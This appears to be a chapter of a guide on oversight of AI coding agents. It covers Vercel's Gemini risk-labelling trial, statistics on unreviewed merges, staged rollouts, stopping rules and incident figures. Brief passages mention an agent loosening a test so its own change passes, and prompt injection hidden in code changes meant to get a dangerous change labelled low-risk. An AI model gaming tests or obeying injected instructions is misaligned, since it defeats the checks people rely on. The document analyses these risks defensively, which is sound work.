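Vercel, which hosts websites, ran a trial on a code repository that includes its marketing site, sign-up flow and customer dashboards. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that changes had waited an average of 29 hours to merge, although reviewers approved more than half of them without a comment. Google's Gemini model now labels each change high-risk or low-risk, at a cost of about 5 cents. It should label changes to payments, logins, security or stored data high-risk, and changes to styling, documentation or tests low-risk. A person always reviews any change that affects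 more than about 100 files or anything in a list of protected folders.

The trial had three phases:

1. Gemini labelled every change, but the label had no effect. Vercel compared the labels with its own judgement and spent about three weeks improving the instructions.
2. Gemini's label and reasons appeared as a comment on each change, with a link for engineers to report mistakes.
3. Low-risk changes no longer needed a human reviewer, though developers could still ask for one.

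Before the trial began, Vercel decided to end it if the revert rate exceeded three times the usual 1.7%, if rollbacks of the live site exceeded 7.2 a week, or if the team came to dislike the system.

Developers at Vercel merged 671 low-risk changes without review, and none were reverted. With 95% confidence, the true revert rate is below about 0.6%, within the company's limit of 1%. Vercel reverted two of the 513 low-risk changes that were reviewed. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Reviewers had fewer changes to read and got to large high-risk ones in 9 hours instead of 25. They raised security concerns on 27% of high-risk changes, up from 6%.

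The order of the phases is worth copying because it let Vercel measure the labels' accuracy before anything depended on them. Writing down the stopping rules in advance is also worth copying, but the shop should choose stricter ones. Vercel based its 5.1% limit on the revert rate for all changes. Low-risk changes that were still reviewed had a revert rate of 0.39%, so unreviewed ones could have been reverted 13 times as often without reaching the limit.

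The two groups of low-risk changes aren't a fair comparison either, because developers chose which changes to have reviewed. They probably asked for a review when they had doubts, which would make the unreviewed group safer from the start. Even if both groups had the same true revert rate, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about one time in five. The trial therefore can't show whether skipping review made a difference. It also gives little reassurance about changes that an agent writes and submits alone, because no developer is there to ask for a review when in doubt.

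Gemini gave the high-risk label to 93% of the changes that affected stored data and 92% of those that affected security, so it missed 7% to 8%. If 20 of the 400 changes in a week were of these kinds, one or two would merge unreviewed unless the protected folders stopped them. Vercel says it would rather have too many high-risk labels than too few, yet Gemini labels a change "low" if it finds no evidence of risk in the code. That is a weakness when the mistake is something the code leaves out, such as the older table that the agent overlooked in the shop's language migration. A script that rewrites customer records should at least get the high-risk label, though.

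A count of reverts also leaves out faults that nobody notices and faults that somebody fixes with a new change. Vercel usually merges 671 unreviewed changes in about three weeks, and the shop might well wait longer than that for its first complaint about English letters.

Someone could also hide instructions to Gemini in a code change. Vercel strips invisible characters, gives the model no tools, and never lets changes from unknown contributors skip review. The company says the worst a successful attack could do is get one low-risk change approved. That is too optimistic, because an attacker would be trying to get a dangerous change labelled low-risk.

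The only rollback linked to an incident involved a change that Gemini had labelled high-risk and a human reviewer had approved.

### How often agents' changes merge unreviewed

Estimates vary widely, mostly because sources disagree about who counts as a reviewer. Amplifying's *Autonomy* and *Coding Agents* (2026) sample public repositories and count only human reviewers other than the author. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) also uses public repositories. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, has data from more than 1,300 companies.

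| Source and period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifying, July–August 2026 | Merged agent changes with no human reviewer | 54.5% of 268 |
| Amplifying, May–June 2026 | The same | 44.3% of 230 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, early 2026 | The same, by their definition | About 14%, down from over 50% in mid-2025 |
| Jellyfish, August 2026 | All merged changes with AI as the only reviewer | 0.7% at the median company |

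Agarwal and colleagues report that another 40.1% of agent changes were examined only by the developer who started the agent. Adding that to their 14% gives about 54%, close to Amplifying's latest figure, though the two shares may not cover the same period. The distinction matters for the shop because a developer who wrote the request "add a preferred language field" may share the agent's belief that no such field exists.

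The increase from 44.3% to 54.5% in Amplifying's data may come partly from the agents it added between the two samples. The differences between agents are larger than this increase. In the later sample, 79.5% of GitHub Copilot's merged changes had a human reviewer, compared with 32% of those by OpenAI's Codex. Public repositories also include many small projects with no colleague to review changes.

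The Jellyfish figure is so low partly because it includes human-written changes and excludes changes that had no review at all. The share is 3.5% or more among the companies that most often merge changes without human review.

AI reviewers are common even where people also take part. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of agent pull requests had some recorded review, but agents were the only reviewers in 58% of those cases. That leaves about 30% with any recorded human review, though a maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote, and only 14% had clear and consistently applied standards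 for reviewing AI code.

A widely repeated figure from the code editor Cursor is the share of agent changes that developers commit without a separate step to accept them, which rose from 7% in January 2026 to 36.3% in May, according to Hyrax (2026). Gergely, in *The Pulse*, presents a similar figure as the share of developers who no longer check the code. But somebody may still review a commit before it merges, so the Cursor figure doesn't measure how many changes merge without human review.

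Unreviewed merging seems to be growing inside companies. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) reports a 76.3% increase in unreviewed merges, based on data from 22,000 developers, but doesn't give their share of all merges. Incidents per pull request rose by 14.5% and monthly incidents by 125.4%. These figures imply that monthly pull requests nearly doubled (2.254 / 1.145 = 1.97), so most of the extra incidents came from more changes rather than worse ones. Faros sells tools for managing this problem, and its figures can't show that skipped reviews caused any of the incidents.

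### What human review is for

Vercel is too harsh in calling its old mandatory reviews "theater" because 52% of them produced nothing. Careful reviewers also approve correct changes without comment, and the other 48% may have led to fixes before merging. Review also has purposes besides finding faults.

Skipping human review can reduce a team's shared knowledge of its code. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of code review from 3,100 blog posts and online discussions by software practitioners. According to the theory, a team comes to understand its own code by reading changes closely, and this understanding makes later reviews effective. If people stop reading low-risk changes, they may get worse at judging high-risk ones. The theory reflects what practitioners believe and nobody has tested it yet, but the mechanism is plausible. For example, if a shop's mailing program fails at night,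 an engineer who has never seen its code will take longer to repair it.

Teams disagree about how much it matters that developers lose knowledge of the code when they review less of it. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code, and Anthropic's team says that nobody keeps a complete picture of it in mind, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team still requires human approval for riskier changes. Adams and colleagues consider the loss of knowledge acceptable at Meta for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but they warn that this may change as RADAR takes on more. At Vercel, developers still asked for reviews on 43% of low-risk changes, partly to share knowledge, although 70% of those reviews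 had no comments.

Another purpose is accountability. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites a survey in which 93% of organisations had a formal review process for AI-generated code but only 56% always enforced it. When this code failed in production, 46% held a senior technology executive responsible and 7% the developer who had released it. An executive who has never seen the change can do little to prevent the next one like it. Meta's on-call requirement partly solves this for changes by human authors, because the author's team has to deal with the consequences. The shop could name an owner for each kind of change that its agent may merge alone.

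Auditors may also want evidence of who approved what. Vercel argues that the rules it follows require a consistent, documented process for authorising changes, but not necessarily a human reviewer. It adds that its model now writes a reason for every label, whereas half of the old approvals had no explanation. This makes the record easier to check, but a model's written reason doesn't show that anyone understood the change. Meta keeps code covered by financial-reporting law out of RADAR, so a company should ask its auditors before copying Vercel.

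An AI reviewer can do some of the fault-finding that a human reviewer would, but if it uses the same model as the agent that wrote the code, it may repeat that agent's misreadings, as Mehta's agents repeated theirs from one attempt to the next. AI reviews can also include many comments that aren't useful. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 98 rejected pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed, and in 60% of them, at most 30% of the comments were useful. Across its full sample of 3,109 pull requests, developers merged 45% of those with only AI reviews and 68% of those with only human reviews. The gap may partly reflect which pull requests people chose to review.

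### A rule for the shop

The shop could start by listing the changes that always need a human reviewer, such as anything that touches payments, logins, permissions or customer records. The risk label would then apply only to all other changes.

Tests need particular care. Vercel treats them as low-risk. Meta's AI reviewer accepts new tests as safe, but RADAR doesn't let runbooks with "test" in their names merge changes unreviewed, to protect the systems that run the tests. Meta's caution makes sense because every other unreviewed change depends on those tests. If an agent loosens a test to get its own change through, every later change is checked less strictly too. The shop could let its agent add tests freely but require a person to approve any edit or deletion. A person should also approve any change to the classifier's instructions or the list of protected folders.

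The shop can also measure how often low-risk changes contain serious faults that a reviewer would catch, something Meta and Vercel did not do. Suppose 600 of its 1,000 monthly changes are low-risk. A person reviews a random 60 of them before they merge, which takes 15 hours a month instead of the 150 needed for all 600. The reviewers shouldn't know that these changes are labeled low-risk, or they may skim. If they find no serious faults in 300 changes over five months, the rate of serious faults that a reviewer would catch is probably below 1%. If they find several, the shop can tighten the threshold without waiting for customers to complain.

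## Limiting and tracking errors after release

Some faults will reach customers however carefully the shop tests and reviews its agent's changes. The shop can tolerate many of these faults if they affect only a few customers and it can withdraw the faulty code quickly.

Suppose the agent rewrites the checkout page. The shop can deploy the new page behind a feature flag, a switch that turns a piece of code on or off without another deployment. The flag is off at first, so customers still see the old page. The shop then turns it on for its own staff, then for 1% of customers, then for 10%, and finally for everyone. A monitoring program counts failed requests on both pages. If the new page's failure rate exceeds a limit the shop wrote down beforehand (the stopping rule), the program turns the flag off without waiting for a person, which is called an automatic rollback.

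A fault that breaks the checkout for all customers for 20 minutes uses nearly half of the shop's monthly error budget of 43.2 minutes. If the fault reaches only 10% of customers and the feature flag is turned off after four minutes, it uses the equivalent of 0.4 minutes.

### Rootly's move from merge to rollout

Rootly, which sells incident management software, has made the rollout its main safety check. For two years it kept pull requests to a few hundred lines, according to InfoQ's *Rootly Drops Small PR Rule as Agentic AI Changes Code Review Economics*. But agents tend to produce a whole feature at once, including the migration, the web page and the tests. When Rootly made them split each feature into small pull requests, reviewers had to keep several open at once, because a comment on one often depended on a decision in another.

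Rootly dropped the size limit. An AI reviewer now reports what users would see break if a change had a bug, and a human reviewer starts from that report. Every significant feature sits behind a flag that is off when the code merges. Rootly then turns the feature on in stages, first for its own team, then for a handful of customers, then for 10%, and finally for everyone.

Every pull request must also describe how to undo the change safely, including any repairs to data. If the shop's agent planned to delete the older language table as a duplicate, it would have to explain how to get the table back. The agent might write "restore from backup" without checking that a backup exists, so somebody should test the plan on a copy of the data.

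Rootly's engineers write that AI bugs usually involve working code "applied to the wrong thing", such as a migration that drops a column another program still uses. A flag can't limit the effects of such a migration to a few customers. Rootly also has a commercial interest in the stage it moved its main check to, and InfoQ's article gives no incident figures from before and after the move.

### How long a fault takes to show

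Suppose the new checkout page fails on 1 request in 1,000. The chance of at least one failure in *n* requests is 1 − 0.999^n, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 requests. If the shop gets 10,000 requests an hour, the time this takes depends on the share of traffic that goes to the new page:

3,000 / (10,000 × 1%) = 30 hours

3,000 / (10,000 × 10%) = 3 hours

| Share of traffic | Time for 3,000 requests | Failures per hour if 1 request in 1,000 fails | Failures per hour if every request fails |
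|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 hours | 0.1 | 100 |
| 10% | 3 hours | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 18 minutes | 10 | 10,000 |

The rare fault causes about three failures in the new version's first 3,000 requests, whatever share of traffic that version receives, so a slow rollout doesn't reduce the harm done before anyone notices the fault. A small share does limit the damage between the first failure and the rollback. It also limits the damage from a fault that breaks every request, which is obvious within minutes even at 1% of traffic.

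The shop can therefore use a short stage at 1% to catch common faults and a longer one at 10% to find rarer ones. An hour at 1% gives 100 requests, enough to rule out a failure rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. Another three hours at 10% lowers that limit to 0.1%. The schedule takes four hours instead of 30, and a page that fails every time would affect about 100 requests in the first hour, even if nobody reacted.

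The early customers also need to resemble the later ones. If the shop first tests each release on its own staff and a few volunteers, and they all read English, the rollout will have the same gap as the sandbox. A random sample of customers avoids this, but the shop should draw a new one for each release so that the same 1% aren't always the first to encounter faults.

### Setting the stopping rule

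Real pages also fail for reasons unrelated to the latest change. If 1 request in 1,000 fails on the old page, rolling back at the first failure would reject about 95% of good releases by the 3,000th request. Rolling back at the eighth failure would reject only about 1%. It would almost always catch a page that fails five times as often as the old one, but would catch a page that fails twice as often only about a quarter of the time.

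The shop would need about 16,000 requests to catch a doubling of the error rate 95% of the time, with false alarms on no more than 5% of good releases. Collecting them would take 16 hours if the new page gets 10% of traffic, and nearly a week if it gets 1%. A small shop with only 100 requests an hour would need nearly a week even if every customer got the new page, so a staged rollout gives it little protection against subtle faults.

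Waiting longer has another drawback when agents produce many changes. With 1,000 releases a month and a four-hour rollout for each, Little's law gives an average of 5.6 rollouts in progress. With 30-hour rollouts, the average would be about 42, making it hard to tell which change caused a rise in failures. Separate flags help because the shop can turn off one change at a time. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled as it adopted AI, and it responded by changing its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

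### What a rollback can't undo

| Error | What remains after the rollback | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The checkout page crashes | Lost sales | A small first stage |
| A script overwrites or deletes records | The wrong or missing records | Working in batches and keeping the old data |
| A page reveals a password or customers' addresses | Any copies that other people have made | Keeping secrets where the page's code can't read them |
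| The shop charges customers twice | The charges, and any overdraft fees they caused | A cap on the total the program can charge per hour |

The shop can limit how much data is overwritten by running its script in batches, as in a staged rollout. A first batch of 1% of its 500,000 customers would contain about 400 of the 40,000 who chose another language. Repairing 400 records is much easier than repairing 40,000, if the older table still exists.

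Releasing a change in batches does little to limit the harm from a leak. If a page reveals the password to the customer database, one visitor can copy every customer's data, even if only 1% of customers are shown the page. The shop can change the password, but it can't make leaked home addresses private again. A double charge is easier to reverse, although a refund next week won't help a customer whose rent payment bounced today. The shop should decide before release whether changes like these are safe enough, and use the rollout to limit the harm from errors it missed.

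A rollback also depends on a person or program noticing the fault. The monitoring program would count a letter in the wrong language as a success because the mailing program sent it without an error, so the rollout could run for a month with no sign of a problem. To catch this, the shop has to monitor results as well as failures. If about 8% of its letters normally go out in other languages and the share drops to zero on the day of a release, something is wrong.

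### Reverts at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how quality changes as AI writes more code. It studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

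He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8, so the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

This is good evidence that quality did not collapse but weaker evidence that it held up, and the researchers warn that reverts miss incidents and many defects. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. Some of those fixes may have cleared up old problems, while others may have repaired what the agents had just broken, and the researchers couldn't separate the two using the company's data. They found no sign that developers were especially likely to open a bug fix within two weeks of merging AI-authored code.

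The company also opened 3.1 times as many pull requests as before. Even if the share of bad ones had stayed the same, its customers would have encountered about three times as many faults.

### Surveys of stability and outages

DORA, a Google research programme, has long surveyed software teams about how often they deploy and how often their deployments fail. Its 2025 report found AI adoption "currently associated with increasing instability" (quoted in RedMonk, 2025), although adoption was now associated with faster delivery rather than slower. DORA estimated that, of two otherwise similar people, the one who uses AI more will report more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the effects are relative, measured in standard deviations, so they don't convert directly into a number of failed releases.

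That survey is probably the last of its kind, and it provides little evidence about agents. Google has decided to stop running it, and 61% of the developers in the 2025 edition had never interacted with an AI agent, according to *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026), an interview with the technology writer.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), a guide to estimating costs and benefits, predicts a temporary period of instability after a company adopts AI. It recommends watching the change failure rate, the share of deployments that cause a failure needing prompt repair. In the guide's model, this rate rises from 5% to 6%, according to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). If a team also doubles its deployments from 100 to 200 a month, its monthly failures rise from 5 to 12.

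The same post credits DORA with finding a 242% rise in incidents per pull request. That number probably comes from Faros, since Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* gives 242.7% as Faros' own 2026 result. However, Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* puts the rise at 14.5%. The two figures presumably compare different teams or periods, and neither is a reliable measure of the effect of AI in general.

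In an October 2026 survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies, 81% said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). The survey comes from Undo, which sells debugging tools and benefits if companies worry about bugs. It covered only companies with complex, mission-critical software, where incidents are likely to matter most.

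The 81% is compatible with a very low error rate. Suppose each company makes 1,000 releases a month and 1 release in 3,600 causes an outage linked to AI. Over six months,

1 − e^(−6,000/3,600) = 81%

of the companies would have at least one. A company with a single brief incident counts the same as one with fifty, and the figure includes no comparison with outages that people caused without AI.

### Amazon's outages

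In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week. One lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing prices, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. An internal briefing note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Financial Times findings reported in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

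Amazon disputes much of this. It told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. It also denied that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. According to Wharton, Amazon blamed an engineer who had acted on inaccurate information.

Amazon has confirmed that one incident had some connection to AI, but not that AI-written code took down its shop. The briefing note still deserves serious attention because it was written for colleagues rather than for the press. The two accounts may also use different definitions, since an engineer who follows bad advice from an AI tool makes an "AI-assisted" change without deploying any AI-written code. The shop's incident records should therefore separately state whether an agent wrote the change, carried out the action or gave the advice.

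### Why the figures disagree

Suppose the shop goes from 200 changes a month to 1,000 after adopting agents, and the share that cause an incident falls from 1% to 0.6%. Incidents rise from two a month to six. The shop could truthfully report either that its incident rate fell by 40% or that its incidents tripled. If Undo asked whether it had experienced an incident linked to AI in the past six months, the shop would almost certainly say yes.

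According to figures quoted in Coelho's interview, Anthropic merged around 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day by September. To keep the daily number of bad changes constant, the share of changes that were bad would have needed to fall to about a twelfth of its May level.

Reverts and incidents can also move in opposite directions, because developers fix many incidents with a new change and revert some changes that caused no incident, such as unpopular features. If agents make fixes quicker to write, teams may revert less often while having just as many incidents.

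A log records only what somebody set it up to record, so it would miss the shop's English letters. A survey can pick up problems that logs miss, but a manager who has just read about AI outages may blame AI for the next outage without much evidence. Logs are better for tracking one team over time, as long as the team doesn't change what it counts as an incident.

The age of a figure matters too. At the start of 2026, the share of automated builds and tests that passed on companies' main shared code was at a five-year low. By August it had recovered, according to Confident Commit's *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), which draws on 22 million runs at CircleCI, a company that sells build and test automation. These checks happen before production, so they don't show that outages fell, but they suggest that a poor figure from January may have been out of date by the autumn.

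The shop's own monthly records will be more useful to it than any of these studies. It could track incidents, incidents per change, minutes of downtime, wrong records, and how long each fault took to notice and repair.

### When to tighten or relax a limit

Monthly failure rates vary by chance. DX reports that many organisations' change failure rates now swing by three percentage points around an industry benchmark of 4%, and says that AI has amplified these swings but did not create them. A team with 200 releases a month and a constant 4% chance of failure per release would record a rate between about 1.5% and 6.5% in most months. If it tightened its limits after every bad month and relaxed them after every good one, it would mostly be reacting to chance.

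If the shop meets its 0.4% target, it will still have at least one bad release in 55% of months, but three or more in only about 5%. One bad release in a month is therefore no reason to think the rate has changed, but three justify slower rollouts or more review until the shop finds the cause.

An incident also shows how a fault got through, which can justify a change even when the error rate is acceptable. If the shop discovers that its agent can reach the live database through a forgotten password, it should stop that kind of work at once. The same applies if it loses data that it can't restore. It should tighten the rule only for the affected kind of change, since slowing down changes to the website's colours won't protect the database. It helps to write down what would end the restriction, such as a new backup that staff have tested. Otherwise temporary rules tend to become permanent,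 and people start working around them.

Relaxing a limit takes more evidence. To support its 0.4% target, the shop needs 748 releases in a row without a bad one. That takes nearly four months at 200 releases a month, or about three weeks at 1,000. Releases from the last few weeks shouldn't count yet if customers usually take three weeks to complain. The shop should then relax one thing at a time, such as the length of a rollout stage, and track the newly permitted changes separately so that the older, safer ones don't hide a problem. A run of 748 good releases can't justify loosening the cap on losing all the customer records.

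Changing an agent's model, prompt or tools makes the old measurements unreliable. The 748 clean releases came from the old agent, and even Meta's 60-day records for its runbooks would be weak evidence just after a change of model. The new agent may well be better on average but fail at different tasks, and the shop's checks, which it developed in response to the old agent's mistakes, may miss those failures. A new tool can matter more than a new model if it gives the agent access to something it couldn't access before.

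Starting again from zero after every change would be impractical. If the shop gave the new model a tenth of its 200 monthly releases, it would need more than three years to collect 748, and by then the model would be long obsolete. It can instead rerun its test tasks, which takes days, and bring back human review and longer rollouts for the first few weeks. If the new agent passes the tests and its early releases look normal, the shop can return to the old limits sooner than the release count alone would justify. It can also combine small prompt changes into one monthly update, so that each set of measurements stays valid a little longer.

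A team can't limit and track agents' errors well unless it knows which agent made each change. Three new Claude models came out during the period He and colleagues studied, but the company's logs didn't record which model a developer was using. This is partly why the researchers couldn't work out how much each new model had contributed. A team can avoid this problem with little effort by storing the model's version, instructions and list of tools with every pull request.
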